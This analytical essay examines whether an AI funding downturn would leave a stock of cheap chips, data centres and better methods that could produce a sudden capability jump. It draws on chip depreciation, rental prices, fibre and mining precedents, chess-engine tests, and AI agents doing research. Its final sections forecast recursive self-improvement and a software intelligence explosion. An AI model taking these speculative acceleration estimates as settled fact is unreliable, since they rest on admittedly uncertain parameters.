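| GPUs typical of AI research | 2006–2021 | 2.07 years | 5.3 times |
| AI chips, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years (1.4 to 2.3) | 7.3 times |

The extra money from the AI boom may have sped up hardware progress surprisingly little. The older rate of improvement for GPUs typical of AI research falls within the uncertainty of the recent one, although Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose many times over between the two periods. Chipmakers may have kept much of the money as profit, in which case they could lose a lot of it without slowing down. Or each improvement may now cost far more than the last, so that chipmakers need today's revenue just to maintain the old pace. These figures are not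 enough to tell which explanation is right, but a winter would slow progress much more in the second case.

Progress is also uneven. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year from the start of 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A two-year winter might therefore include a large improvement or almost none, depending on when it began. If Nvidia delayed one generation by two years to save money, that single delay would deprive buyers of most of the gain for that period.

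Estimates of how much more computing hardware can improve differ enormously. *Predicting GPU Performance* cites one analysis that transistor density could still rise 20- to 100-fold, and a forecast by Ajeya Cotra that the cost of computation would level off after improving about a millionfold from 2020. At a doubling every 2.5 years, a millionfold improvement would take 50 years. If the more pessimistic forecasts are right, the limits would affect a winter in the 2030s much more than one that began in 2027 with new chips already in development.

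### What slower progress would do to old chips

If technical limits and low funding lengthened the doubling time for performance per dollar to five years, new chips would be only twice as good after a five-year winter, instead of about four times as good at the 2006–2021 rate. Cheaper new hardware would then add less to the overhang, but existing chips would be worth more because their replacements would be a smaller improvement.

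An H100's running costs show how strong this effect could be. Spread over five years, the chip's $30,000 price comes to $6,000 a year, and electricity adds $600 a year. Someone who already owns an H100 pays only for the electricity. To do the same work for less, a new chip has to be more than 11 times as good, both per dollar and per unit of electricity. At the recent doubling time of 1.7 years, that takes about six years. It takes nearly nine years if the doubling time is 2.5 years, and 17 if it is five, though the old chip might wear out first.

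These figures leave out cooling, staff and data-centre space, whose costs shorten the time an old chip is worth running. During a boom, space and power are expensive, so a company may replace working chips to make room for better ones. In a winter, with many data centres half empty, an owner would have less reason to replace them.

Price cuts on new chips would help developers buy hardware, but they would also make some of the older stock worthless sooner. If chipmakers gave up most of their profits and cut prices by two thirds, a new chip would have to be only about 4.3 times as good as an H100 to replace it. At a doubling time of 2.5 years, that would take a little over five years instead of nearly nine.

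## What happens to chips and data centres built before a crash

Computation cannot be stored, so a chip that sits idle one day cannot do extra work the next to make up for it. Chips can be kept through an AI winter, but they lose value each year because some break and new chips do more for the same money.

Amazon already keeps AI chips in warehouses because some of its sites don't have enough power to run them, not because demand is low. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) reports, from internal emails seen by Business Insider, that Amazon's cloud division expected to receive about $5 billion of Nvidia's GB300 server racks in August and about $3 billion more every month after that. At roughly $50,000 per chip, $3 billion buys about 60,000 chips. If performance per dollar keeps rising by 49% a year, then after a rack has sat unused for a year, the same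 money will buy about one and a half times as much computing power.

### When an owner would keep an old chip running

After a funding collapse, it makes sense for an owner to keep running a chip as long as it earns more than the cost of its power, cooling, repairs and space, whatever the owner originally paid for it. An H100 uses $600 of electricity a year, or 7 cents an hour. If the rest of the server, the cooling, the staff and the building bring the running cost to 50 cents an hour, and the chip rents for 60 cents, the owner makes less than $900 a year. That is a poor return on $30,000, but it is more than the owner would make by switching the chip off.

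H100s were renting for about $2.74 an hour in October 2026, so on these assumptions rents could fall by about four fifths before owners had reason to shut the chips down. If an owner went bankrupt, a lender who seized the chips would face the same choice.

If rents fell below running costs, the owner could sell to someone with cheaper electricity or more profitable work. A market for such sales opened in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026). (The A100 is the generation before the H100.) The owner could also store the chip and wait, but this pays only if rents recover before newer chips make the old one worthless, and few owners who are short of money would take that risk.

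Most surviving chips would therefore probably stay in use through the winter, at low prices. Those already used by AI developers would not count as part of the overhang, but those rendering films or choosing adverts would, because AI developers with new money could cheaply outbid the current users.

### How many chips would survive

Epoch AI assumes that an AI chip typically lasts three to six years. During 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 419 unplanned interruptions, about half of them caused by faulty GPUs or their memory. If every such fault had destroyed a chip, about 9% of chips would fail each year and a little over 60% would still work after five years. Permanent failures are probably rarer, because a restart or repair can fix many faults, though the rate may rise as chips age.

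The age of the chips at the time of a crash matters as much as their lifespan. If chipmakers kept adding 2.5 times as much computing power each year as the year before, 60% of the world's AI compute would be less than a year old when the crash came, and 84% would be less than two years old. The table shows how much of that compute would still work after a winter in which nobody bought any chips, assuming every chip lasted exactly as long as stated.

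| Working life | After a 2-year winter | After a 3-year winter | After a 5-year winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 years | 84% | 60% | 0% |
| 5 years | 94% | 84% | 0% |
| 6 years | 97% | 94% | 60% |

Real chips would fail at different times, so the estimates of zero surviving chips are too low. But Epoch AI's range of lifespans is wide enough that a three-year winter could leave nearly all of the old chips working, or hardly any. Leftover chips could contribute most to a jump after a short winter, while cheaper new chips would contribute most after a long one, so the two contributions would rarely both be large.

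### The dispute over depreciation

Companies spread the cost of equipment over the years they expect to use it, a practice called depreciation. A $30,000 chip costs $10,000 a year over three years but $5,000 a year over six, so assuming a longer life raises reported profits at first.

Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, argued in 2025 that large technology companies were inflating their earnings in this way. According to the newsletter *burry was right about the chips he didn't know about the software*, Google and Microsoft had lengthened the assumed life of their GPUs from three years to six, and Meta from three to five and a half. Burry estimated that this would understate depreciation by $176 billion through 2028. *Depreciation* (2025), a blog post, describes the same problem in bitcoin mining, where companies spread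 the cost of their machines over five years although one estimate put their economic life at 16 months.

Nvidia disagreed. Blockworks' *Friday charts* quotes its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, as saying that A100s shipped six years earlier were still running at full utilisation. That slightly exaggerates their age, since Epoch AI dates the first shipments to June 2020 and Kress was speaking in November 2025. An executive at an early neocloud, quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve*, likewise said that the company was still using GPUs it had already fully written off. Both benefit if investors think that chips last a long time. But in 2025 Amazon, one of the largest buyers of this equipment, cut the assumed life of some servers from six years to five.

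The dispute is about whether old chips earn enough to repay their purchase price. To stay in use through a winter, a chip only has to earn more than it costs to run. So even if Burry is right about the companies' profits, millions of old chips could still be working when investors return.

### What old chips earned in 2026

Rents for H100s rose during much of 2026, although the chip was already four years old. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps arrange rentals, tracks the price of one-year contracts. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports hourly cloud rents from Ornn, a platform for trading compute. For October, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) compares an index of actual deals with the prices 34 providers advertised.

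| Date | Type of price | H100 rent per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | One-year contract | $1.70 | SemiAnalysis |
| March 2026 | One-year contract | $2.35 | SemiAnalysis |
| Early August 2026 | Hourly cloud rental | $2.69 | 정 |
| 7 September 2026 | Hourly cloud rental | $3.28 | 정 |
| Mid-October 2026 | Neocloud transactions | $2.74 | EconoTimes |
| Mid-October 2026 | Advertised, median | $3.53 | EconoTimes |

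These prices come from different kinds of deal, so the lower October figure doesn't necessarily mean that rents had fallen since September. The evidence for late November is mixed. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported that H100 rents rose in the week to 28 November. But at about the same time, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. In early December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported brokers' accounts of start-ups that had rented more than they could use.

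Rents were high because chips were scarce. AI agents and freely downloadable models had increased demand, and some operators had delayed new servers because memory was expensive. SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed to two or three years earlier. In September, a B200 rented for about twice as much as an H100 and did slightly more than twice the arithmetic, so customers paid at least as much per operation for the older H100.

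A winter would end that scarcity, so 2026 rents are a poor guide to what chips would earn in one. The market weakened briefly in 2025. *Charts of the Week*, from the venture capital firm a16z, shows H100 and A100 rents falling through the spring and summer before they steadied. The investor Tunguz (2026) adds that by November 2025 a large supply of new B200s had reduced their premium over the older H200 to 28 cents an hour. The premium was back to $1.80 by the second quarter of 2026. When new chips are plentiful, customers can rent one for little more than the price of an old one, so the oldest chips would probably lose their customers first in a winter.

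Cheap AI models might keep some of the old chips in use. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* calculates that the cheapest suitable model that anyone can download completes a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model costs. Ornn sells data on chip prices, so it may have an interest in this result, but it is plausible that customers with less money to spend in a slump would switch to such models and run them on old hardware.

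### The parts that outlast the chips

Buildings, power lines and gas power stations can last for decades, and they often take longer to build than the chips. 龙玥 (2026), in *媒体爆料*, reports that plumbers and electricians are so scarce that Amazon's cloud division is paying to house construction workers near its sites in West Texas for two or three years. Amazon has 13.9 gigawatts of American data-centre capacity in operation and another 44 in development.

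After a winter, a developer could replace the old chips in the same buildings with new ones. If the energy efficiency of chips kept doubling every 2.7 years through a five-year winter, the same electricity supply would support about 3.6 times as much computation. The developer would still have to buy the new chips, but would avoid the wait for power that left Amazon's racks in warehouses. A large supply of electricity that nobody else wanted might therefore contribute more to a rebound than the old chips.

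Owners can lose that supply, though. Some of Amazon's grid agreements have "use it or lose it" terms, so a company that stopped building could forfeit electricity it had reserved. Older halls may also need new wiring and cooling. SemiAnalysis equates 50 megawatts of capacity with about 24,000 GB300 chips. That is about 150 kilowatts for a rack of 72, far more than most halls could supply to a rack before the boom.

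Chip factories also stay usable if somebody maintains the machines and retains people who can operate them. Production could restart sooner in these factories than in newly built ones, but TSMC or a memory maker might have converted its lines to other products by then.

### What happened to the fibre

The telecoms crash of 2000 to 2002 left the best-known stock of unused infrastructure. Telecoms companies had laid huge amounts of optical fibre in the late 1990s, partly because many in the industry believed internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, when it was doubling about once a year. Then many of the expected customers disappeared. Ramzanali (2026), in *After the AI Crash*, counts 4,800 internet companies that had closed by mid-2003, out of an estimated 7,000 to 10,000 launched during the boom.

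By one widely quoted estimate, companies were using only 2.7% of the installed fibre in 2002, and about 85% was still "dark", or unused, in 2005. The price of bandwidth on busy routes fell by roughly 90%. Demand took most of a decade to absorb the surplus. Cheap bandwidth helped online video spread after YouTube opened in 2005, but traffic kept growing year by year and did not jump when the fibre became cheap.

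Those percentages overstate the waste. Digging the trench is the expensive part of laying fibre, so companies had buried many spare strands on purpose. Engineers had also learned to send many colours of light down one strand at once, so a few strands could carry traffic that would once have needed dozens.

The comparison with AI chips also fails on this last point. Fibre lasts for decades, costs almost nothing to leave unused, and can carry far more data when its owner replaces the equipment at each end, but a chip is no faster in its fifth year than in its first. If fibre had lasted only six years, most of what companies laid in 1999 would have failed by the time YouTube launched in 2005. Data centre buildings and their power supplies are much more like fibre, but they can't run AI until someone buys chips for them.

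Most of the fibre had never carried any traffic when the crash came, whereas nearly all the AI chips that had power in 2026 were in use. An AI crash would therefore leave a comparable surplus only if it drove away existing customers.

### How careful investors can still build too much

In hindsight the telecoms companies look reckless. Li (2026), in *Do Major Technology Advancements Lead to Overinvestment?*, a note published by the US Federal Reserve in July, argues that investors can overbuild without making any mistake. They know that a new technology will raise productivity but not by how much, and they can find out only by investing. Output in Li's model depends on whether there is enough capital to exploit the technology fully:

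Output = K₀^(α−1) × K, while K is less than K*

Output = A × K^α, once K reaches K*

*K* is the amount of capital, *K₀* is the amount before the technology arrived, and *K\** is the amount needed to exploit it fully. *A* is the size of the technological advance, and α measures how strongly output responds to capital in normal conditions.

Suppose that *K₀* is 1, α is one third and *A* turns out to be 4, which makes *K\** equal to 8. Doubling capital from 4 to 8 doubles output from 4 to 8, but doubling it again to 16 raises output only to about 10. Nobody knows in advance that the limit is 8. As long as output keeps pace with capital, investors learn only that the limit is higher than the level they have tested so far.

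Each success can make investors more optimistic. Li shows that investment keeps accelerating if investors believe that the risk of being right at the limit, given that they have not yet hit it, falls by more than half each time the tested level of *A* doubles. Investment then grows until it reaches or overshoots the limit. In one numerical example, the boom lasts nine years. American investment in equipment and intellectual property peaked at 11.5% of national output in 2000 and had nearly returned to that share by early 2026.

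In this model, a surplus is capital that the technology cannot use productively. Another technical advance would make it useful again by raising *A*, but money alone would not. That fits the version of the forecast in which someone finds a better method during the winter and can immediately use it on a large stock of hardware.

Li also assumes, for simplicity, that capital never wears out, which is closer to true of fibre than of chips. A surplus of AI chips would shrink within a few years as they wore out, and companies that still had customers would have to start buying again even if demand had not grown.

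### What became of the mining chips

The end of Ethereum mining in 2022 was a test of whether computing hardware can move to AI after its first market collapses. Until that September, people earned the currency ether by mining, which meant solving puzzles on GPUs, most of them ordinary gaming cards. Eleven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Ethereum network changed its rules so that it no longer needed mining, and the owners of millions of GPUs lost their main income from them almost immediately.

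Leading AI developers queued for new H100s instead of training their models on miners' old cards, even though the timing was very good for reuse. A gaming card typically had about a tenth of an H100's memory. Training a large model also requires chips to exchange data constantly, but miners often connected their cards by very slow links because mining requires little data exchange. Specialised bitcoin machines cannot run AI at all, because they can do only one kind of calculation.

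CoreWeave, now one of the largest neoclouds, began as an ether miner in 2017. After cryptocurrency prices fell in 2018, it bought cheap GPUs from other miners, then started renting out its cards for graphics and AI. But the research group EleutherAI used 96 of CoreWeave's A100s, chips designed for data centres, to train a 20-billion-parameter language model released in 2022. CoreWeave had kept its staff and its experience of running GPUs, but it bought new chips for the demanding work.

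Mining sites were easier to reuse than mining chips. Core Scientific, a bitcoin miner that went bankrupt in 2022, agreed in 2024 to house CoreWeave's AI servers because it already had buildings with large electricity supplies.

The miners' chips were harder to reuse for AI because they were never meant for it. Chips left over from an AI boom would already have suitable memory and fast links, often in clusters of thousands, so developers could put them back to work on training much more easily. They would still compete with newer chips, as the mining cards did.

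### Who would own the chips

The neoclouds would probably lose their chips first. BNN Bloomberg's *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026) reports that CoreWeave had around $50 billion of debt in October, and that the cost of insuring it implied a nearly 63% chance of default within five years. That month, The Information asked in *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* how many such companies the market could support. If these companies failed, their lenders would have thousands of chips they had little use for, and would want to sell or rent them out quickly.

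More chips may soon belong to outside investors. According to 龙玥, Amazon has been trying to sell about $8 billion of Nvidia chips to a specially created, largely debt-financed company and then rent them back. If Amazon stopped renting them after a crash, those investors would be in much the same position as a failed neocloud's lenders.

The obvious buyers are the largest technology companies, although they would have less cash to spare than in 2020 and surplus chips of their own. Amazon's operations generated $7.6 billion less than it invested over the year to June 2026, and its managers expect such shortfalls to continue for a few years. A large company that bought chips cheaply and used them for adverts or search could later move them to a training run within weeks. This form of ownership would make a sudden jump in AI easiest, because the chips would have one owner and be in a few large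 sites.

Governments might buy chips that no company wanted. China is a plausible customer, but whether it could legally buy American chips would depend on export rules that have changed repeatedly. According to Epoch AI, the United States banned sales of two Nvidia chips designed for China in October 2023 and of a third in April 2025, but the more powerful H200 was due to go on sale there in 2026. China could also keep buying from its own chipmakers while private investors elsewhere stayed away. If it used its chips to train new models throughout the winter, AI would progress more during those years and less unused compute would be left afterwards.

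Ramzanali wants the US Congress to turn data centres abandoned after a crash into a public cloud, and to fund AI research for public purposes that companies might drop. If the cloud lent its chips to AI researchers, little computing power would be left unused, but some skilled people would stay in the field and could make better use of new chips when money returned. If the government instead reserved the chips for weather forecasting or medical research, more computing power could later be redirected to AI, but only if the government agreed to release it.

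## How quickly extra computing power produces more capable AI

Surviving chips and cheaper new ones could let developers buy far more computation after an AI winter than before it. A sudden jump would also require developers to turn this computation into more capable AI almost at once. How long that takes depends mainly on how much of the hardware is already installed and whether developers have methods that suit it.

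### From a new budget to a new model

A developer with new money needs chips, and somewhere to run them. Epoch AI estimates the typical wait at different levels of investment:

| What the developer needs | Investment | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Tens of thousands of its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
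| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgraded chip factories | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Projects can be faster than these times. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. After a winter, many halls, power lines and factories would already exist, so most developers would face only the shorter waits until they needed more than the boom had left behind.

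Staff can very quickly redirect chips that are already running. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra model to more secure computer systems. Within a week, the number of GPUs used for one kind of training for Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers moved other models onto the freed chips, which made up for about 85% of the fall. But those researchers already had working software and other projects waiting, which a new team in a half-empty data centre would not have.

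Researchers do trial runs before the main training run. If the main run takes 100 days, trial runs with a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of its computation would together take about 11 days on the same chips. The actual delay is longer because researchers repeat the trials with different settings and have to find out why some fail. OpenAI says developers must also design each improvement, write tests to judge it, build the software to try it at scale and fit it into the main run. A failure at any of these steps can delay the rest.

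Larger training runs also need more data. If developers enlarge the model and its training data in equal proportion, a hundredfold increase in compute requires ten times as much data. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers get around this shortage by having models attempt problems and learn from whether the answers work, so extra compute produces more training data. In biology, the feedback may have to come from laboratory experiments, which extra compute does not speed up.

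The main training run can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and use tools, and test it for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI spent six months on this stage for GPT-4. Altogether, a developer that already had the chips and a competent team might need six months to a year to produce a much better model. One that had to build a data centre first would probably need two or three years.

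Some of the gain could come sooner, because developers can improve an existing model with further training or let it work longer on each problem. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to models that reason at length before answering improved performance about as much as using ten times more compute in the initial training. Developers have already made that move, so not all of that gain would still be available after a winter.

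### Why waits lengthen as projects grow

Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's stock of compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and releasing the resulting model. The figure is rough, and when discussing the uncertainty, Epoch AI starts from eight months instead of a year and considers four months plausible.

Longer construction times also slow investment. Because nobody knows whether a thousandfold increase in computing power would earn back its cost, Epoch AI expects investors to pay for something like a tenfold increase, see how well the products sell, and then decide about the next one. When each increase takes longer to build, investors wait longer for those sales results. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch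 AI expects lengthening waits to delay this until around 2035.

This slowdown had not appeared in OpenAI's budget by 2026, when the company committed to spending roughly three times as much on compute as in 2025. Epoch AI also points out that a laboratory whose total compute is growing more slowly can keep enlarging its training runs for a year or two by giving training a bigger share of that compute. And if tests of AI became better at predicting sales, investors might not wait for the sales themselves.

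After an AI winter, construction would be less of a delay because developers could put new chips in old data centers fairly quickly, but investors who had recently lost money on AI would have more reason than usual to fund new computing power in stages. If each stage increased computing power tenfold and needed six months to install chips, six months to a year to develop a model and a few months of sales, two stages would take about three years. That is fast by ordinary standards, but governments and safety researchers would still have a less capable model to study halfway through.

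### Chess as a controlled case

Researchers can fairly easily test one year's chess programs on another year's hardware, but nobody can rerun the history of language models this way. Many old chess programs still run, and the Elo rating measures their strength on a single scale. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the points in a long match.

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), the LessWrong user hippke tested Stockfish 8, a strong 2016 chess program, at different speeds. The program played 10,000 games against slowed-down copies of itself and against older programs. hippke then matched each speed to the year a home computer could reach it.

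The chess program Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,400 on a modern computer. Its rating fell to 2,850, the level of world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, when it was slowed to about 68 million instructions per second. A 486 desktop computer from 1994 could run at that speed, whereas IBM had needed a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips to beat Kasparov. For this task, better software was therefore equivalent to about ten years of hardware progress, or 100 to 1,000 times more compute.

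The same figures show that each doubling of speed adds little. The modern computer was about 1,500 times as fast as the 486, which is between ten and eleven doublings, and the extra speed added 550 rating points. That is roughly 50 points per doubling, enough to raise a program's expected score against a copy running at half the speed from 50% to 57%. The gain per doubling also shrinks as computers get faster. hippke put it at about 300 points on very slow machines and about 30 after ten doublings.

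The more useful test for an AI winter is to run old software on new hardware. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), also by hippke, compared the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish. Over those eight years, good processors costing less than $1,000 became about eight times as fast for chess. The extra speed raised the 2013 version's rating by 189 points. The gap between the two versions was 379 points on a list that compares many programs and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests, which exaggerate differences. Faster hardware therefore explains 30–50% of the improvement, and better software explains the rest.

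If all work on Stockfish had stopped in 2013 and its users had bought new computers in 2021, they would have closed at most half of the gap. hippke found that the old version needed 32 times as much compute to match the new one. At an eightfold gain every eight years, affordable computers would not have been 32 times as fast as in 2013 until about 2026, so the interruption would have left the users about five years behind.

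hippke tested only fast games, with 30 seconds or less per game. The division between hardware and software is also less clear than it looks, because since version 12 Stockfish has judged positions with a small neural network. Somebody had to train that network, so part of the gain that hippke attributes to software came from compute used before the game began.

Computer chess improved steadily, and gains from hardware alone came slowly. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump in the best program's rating between 1984 and 2018 that was equal to more than ten years of earlier progress. The largest jump it mentions, in 2008, was equal to four years.

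### Software fitted to larger computers

hippke tested old software on a new computer because the AI researcher Paul Christiano had asked for it. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, offered up to $10,000 for experiments that would separate three causes of progress: faster computers, better software, and software better adapted to faster computers. Christiano proposed two matches. One would measure how little compute a new program needs to beat an old one at the level the old one was built for. The other would measure how much compute the old program needs to beat the new one on the new one's own hardware. Any difference between the two ratios would come largely from adaptation.

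hippke's results imply that a team with modern software could have won the 1995 computer chess world championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's compute. A team with the original software and modern hardware could have won for less than a thousandth of the cost, so by this measure hardware mattered more. Software matters far more at today's level of play, because adding compute to the old programs barely helps them reach that level. Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, lost all 1,000 games against Stockfish when hippke gave both the same modern computer and thinking time.

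The relative benefits of better hardware and better software are different for other problems. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the study behind the 22,000-fold estimate of efficiency gains, describes a comparison of SAT solvers, which are programs that look for a way to make a complicated logical statement true. New solvers on old computers solved about as many problems as 20-year-old solvers on new computers. In the game of go, according to a commenter on Christiano's post, a modern neural network on one ordinary processor can beat any of the older programs running on a large cluster.

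The commenter attributed the improvement in go to hardware that made neural networks practical. Another commenter thought chess was a poor guide to AI, because progress is bound to be slow and regular on a problem that researchers have worked on since the 1950s. Both objections are fair, and language models may well gain more from extra compute than chess programs do. The chess tests still show that a technology can get only part of the benefit of plentiful new hardware until people rewrite its software. Methods that developers chose during a winter to suit the computers they could afford would need similar work.

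### Whether methods would improve during a winter

Better methods would help close that gap, and two separate lines of evidence suggest that researchers could keep finding them, though much more slowly.

Gundlach and colleagues, whose experiments tied most of the gain in training efficiency to larger scale, also estimated how much methods improved for very small training runs. Including other researchers' results, they could account for at most a 76-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. That is roughly 1.5-fold a year, or three- to fourfold over a three-year winter, compared with about 23-fold at the usual estimate of 2.8-fold a year. The 76-fold figure may be too high because it comes from multiplying separate improvements together. When the team combined several improvements in one model, the gain was 7.9-fold, not the 21.7-fold that multiplication predicted.

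The equations in Whitfill and colleagues' forecast give a similar figure. In their simplest case, if experimental compute had been tripling every year and then stopped growing, algorithmic efficiency would still rise 4.3-fold over three years. It would rise 2.6-fold if compute fell by half.

Neither figure is precise. Gundlach and colleagues trained models of at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), thousands of times smaller than the leading models. They also compared transformers with an older design that researchers have put much less effort into scaling up, so better settings might shrink the gap. Their study stops in 2023, before most of the progress in reasoning and AI agents.

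If the best methods do depend on scale, a winter might hide progress rather than stop it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, contrast two simple models of capability:

Usual model: Capability = A × T

Extreme dependence on scale: Capability = min(A, T) × T

Let *A* be the quality of the algorithms and *T* the amount of training compute. In the usual model, capability is *A* × *T*. In the extreme model, it is the square of whichever is smaller. Suppose *A* and *T* both start at 8, so capability is 64 in both models. During a winter, researchers raise *A* to 32 while *T* stays at 8. Capability rises to 256 in the usual model but stays at 64 in the extreme model. When funding returns and *T* rises to 32, capability reaches 1,024 in both models, which is a fourfold jump in the usual model and a 16-fold jump in the extreme one.

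This route to a sudden jump depends less on cheap chips than most versions of the forecast do. But researchers would have to find the better algorithms without being able to see them work. Gundlach and colleagues think this would be difficult, since a method that greatly improves large models may improve small ones only modestly, or even make them worse. A researcher with a few rented chips would probably abandon a method that made every test model worse.

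### What scarcity might change

Researchers may also have found so many methods that favour large training runs because developers kept making their runs larger, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest. A laboratory that expects ten times as much compute in two years has little reason to spend those years perfecting small models, though its researchers would have good reason to do so during a winter.

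Barnett found that researchers could have made half of 36 important innovations with eight H100s. He thinks that if compute were restricted, researchers would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and turn to ideas that take less compute to develop. His figures also suggest that researchers could save some compute. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training, because they performed the same mathematics more efficiently. Researchers could test these by running a few steps and checking that the answer had not changed, although this sometimes took dozens of chips at once.

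The Chinese company DeepSeek is the usual example of scarcity leading to efficiency, because it developed its V3 model under American restrictions on advanced chips. Barnett credits DeepSeek with five of the 17 innovations he listed for V3, though he notes that companies tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek could still pay its researchers to work around the chip shortage, whereas an AI winter also makes it hard to keep a research team.

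If scarcity pushes researchers toward methods for small models, a winter would bring more progress while it lasted but a smaller jump afterwards, because those methods might add little to a large training run. A jump is therefore most likely after a winter in which researchers keep working on ideas for large models that they cannot afford to train. Some would do this out of curiosity or in the hope that money would return, but few investors seem likely to fund it.

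### AI systems as researchers during a winter

When researchers left AI during earlier winters, the field lost much of what they knew. A trained AI model is a set of files that stays usable after its developers leave, and anyone can copy a model that has been released for download. If models can do part of the research, a future winter might slow the field less than the loss of staff would suggest.

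AI systems already do a good deal of AI research and development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its software. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI did with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. By mid-August, AI agents at OpenAI were working the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation.

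Agents can also carry out a whole project if somebody defines it. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, the task was to use a weaker model to supervise the training of a stronger one with as little loss of quality as possible. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the lost quality in a week. Claude agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. A small group could afford many such projects in a winter. However, people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

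Agents still need people to direct them. OpenAI found that a researcher had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what agents produced. A laboratory that dismissed most of its staff would want to keep the experienced researchers who choose problems and judge results, but they can most easily find other work.

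AI agents' labour also costs money. The median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of AI computation a day at customer prices, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. That would be an obvious expense to cut in a funding crisis. Low rents for computing hardware would help, though, and an agent's computation costs a laboratory less than it charges customers.

### Why faster researchers do not mean equally fast progress

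Agents speed up writing code much more than they speed up AI progress. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much they produced with its latest model compared with having no AI, and the median answer was four times as much. The company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Anthropic put the overall speed-up of its research and development at "well short of" double, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by August AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but still not twice as fast.

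The overall pace of progress rises by less than researchers' productivity, mainly because research also needs compute for experiments. An agent that writes an experiment in ten minutes still has to wait for the chips to run it. METR guesses in its note that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the overall pace. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses five times in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026). It rejects Anthropic's view that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the gain already observed, which Redwood interprets as something like a 40-fold increase in productivity.

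These guesses allow a rough calculation for a winter. An extended version of Whitfill and colleagues' model combines labour and compute in this way:

Research speed ∝ L^α × E^(1−α)

*L* is research labour, *E* is compute for experiments, and α is the weight of labour. If five times as much labour doubles the speed, α is about 0.43. If a winter halves both the number of researchers and their compute, research runs at half its old speed. If better agents then double what each remaining researcher produces, labour returns to its old level and research runs at 67% of its old speed. That percentage is 73% with METR's guess and 57% with the 40-fold figure.

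The formula assumes that labour can partly replace compute, which may not be true. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this using data from leading AI companies. In their basic model, labour and compute substitute for each other quite easily. In a second model, where experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, they found almost no substitution. In that case, halving compute would halve the speed of research, however many agents a laboratory had. They had little data and could not tell which model was right.

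The computing power available for experiments might not fall at all in the first years of a winter. If rents dropped by four fifths, a laboratory with half its old budget could rent two and a half times as many chips. Agents would then be most useful when customers had abandoned the most working data centres. Agents can run the tedious experiments that a small team would never get round to, which is a better reason to expect new methods from a winter than the hope that researchers freed from commercial pressure will have good ideas.

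### Software progress on fixed hardware

Full automation of research would change the calculation much more. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines what would happen if AI systems could do all the work of AI researchers while the amount of hardware stayed the same, roughly as it would in a winter. This would be recursive self-improvement through software alone.

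Forethought estimates that the efficiency of AI software has been doubling about every six months, a compromise between estimates of eight months for training and about four for running models. At that pace, the same chips would be 64 times as useful after a three-year winter. But the estimate comes from years when compute was growing fast, and Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that much of the efficiency gain in those years would not have appeared on fixed hardware.

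Progress would accelerate if AI researchers improved faster than the remaining problems got harder. Chan and colleagues express this as a number, *r*, with progress speeding up if *r* is above 1 and fading if it is below. They report central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research, with large uncertainty. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

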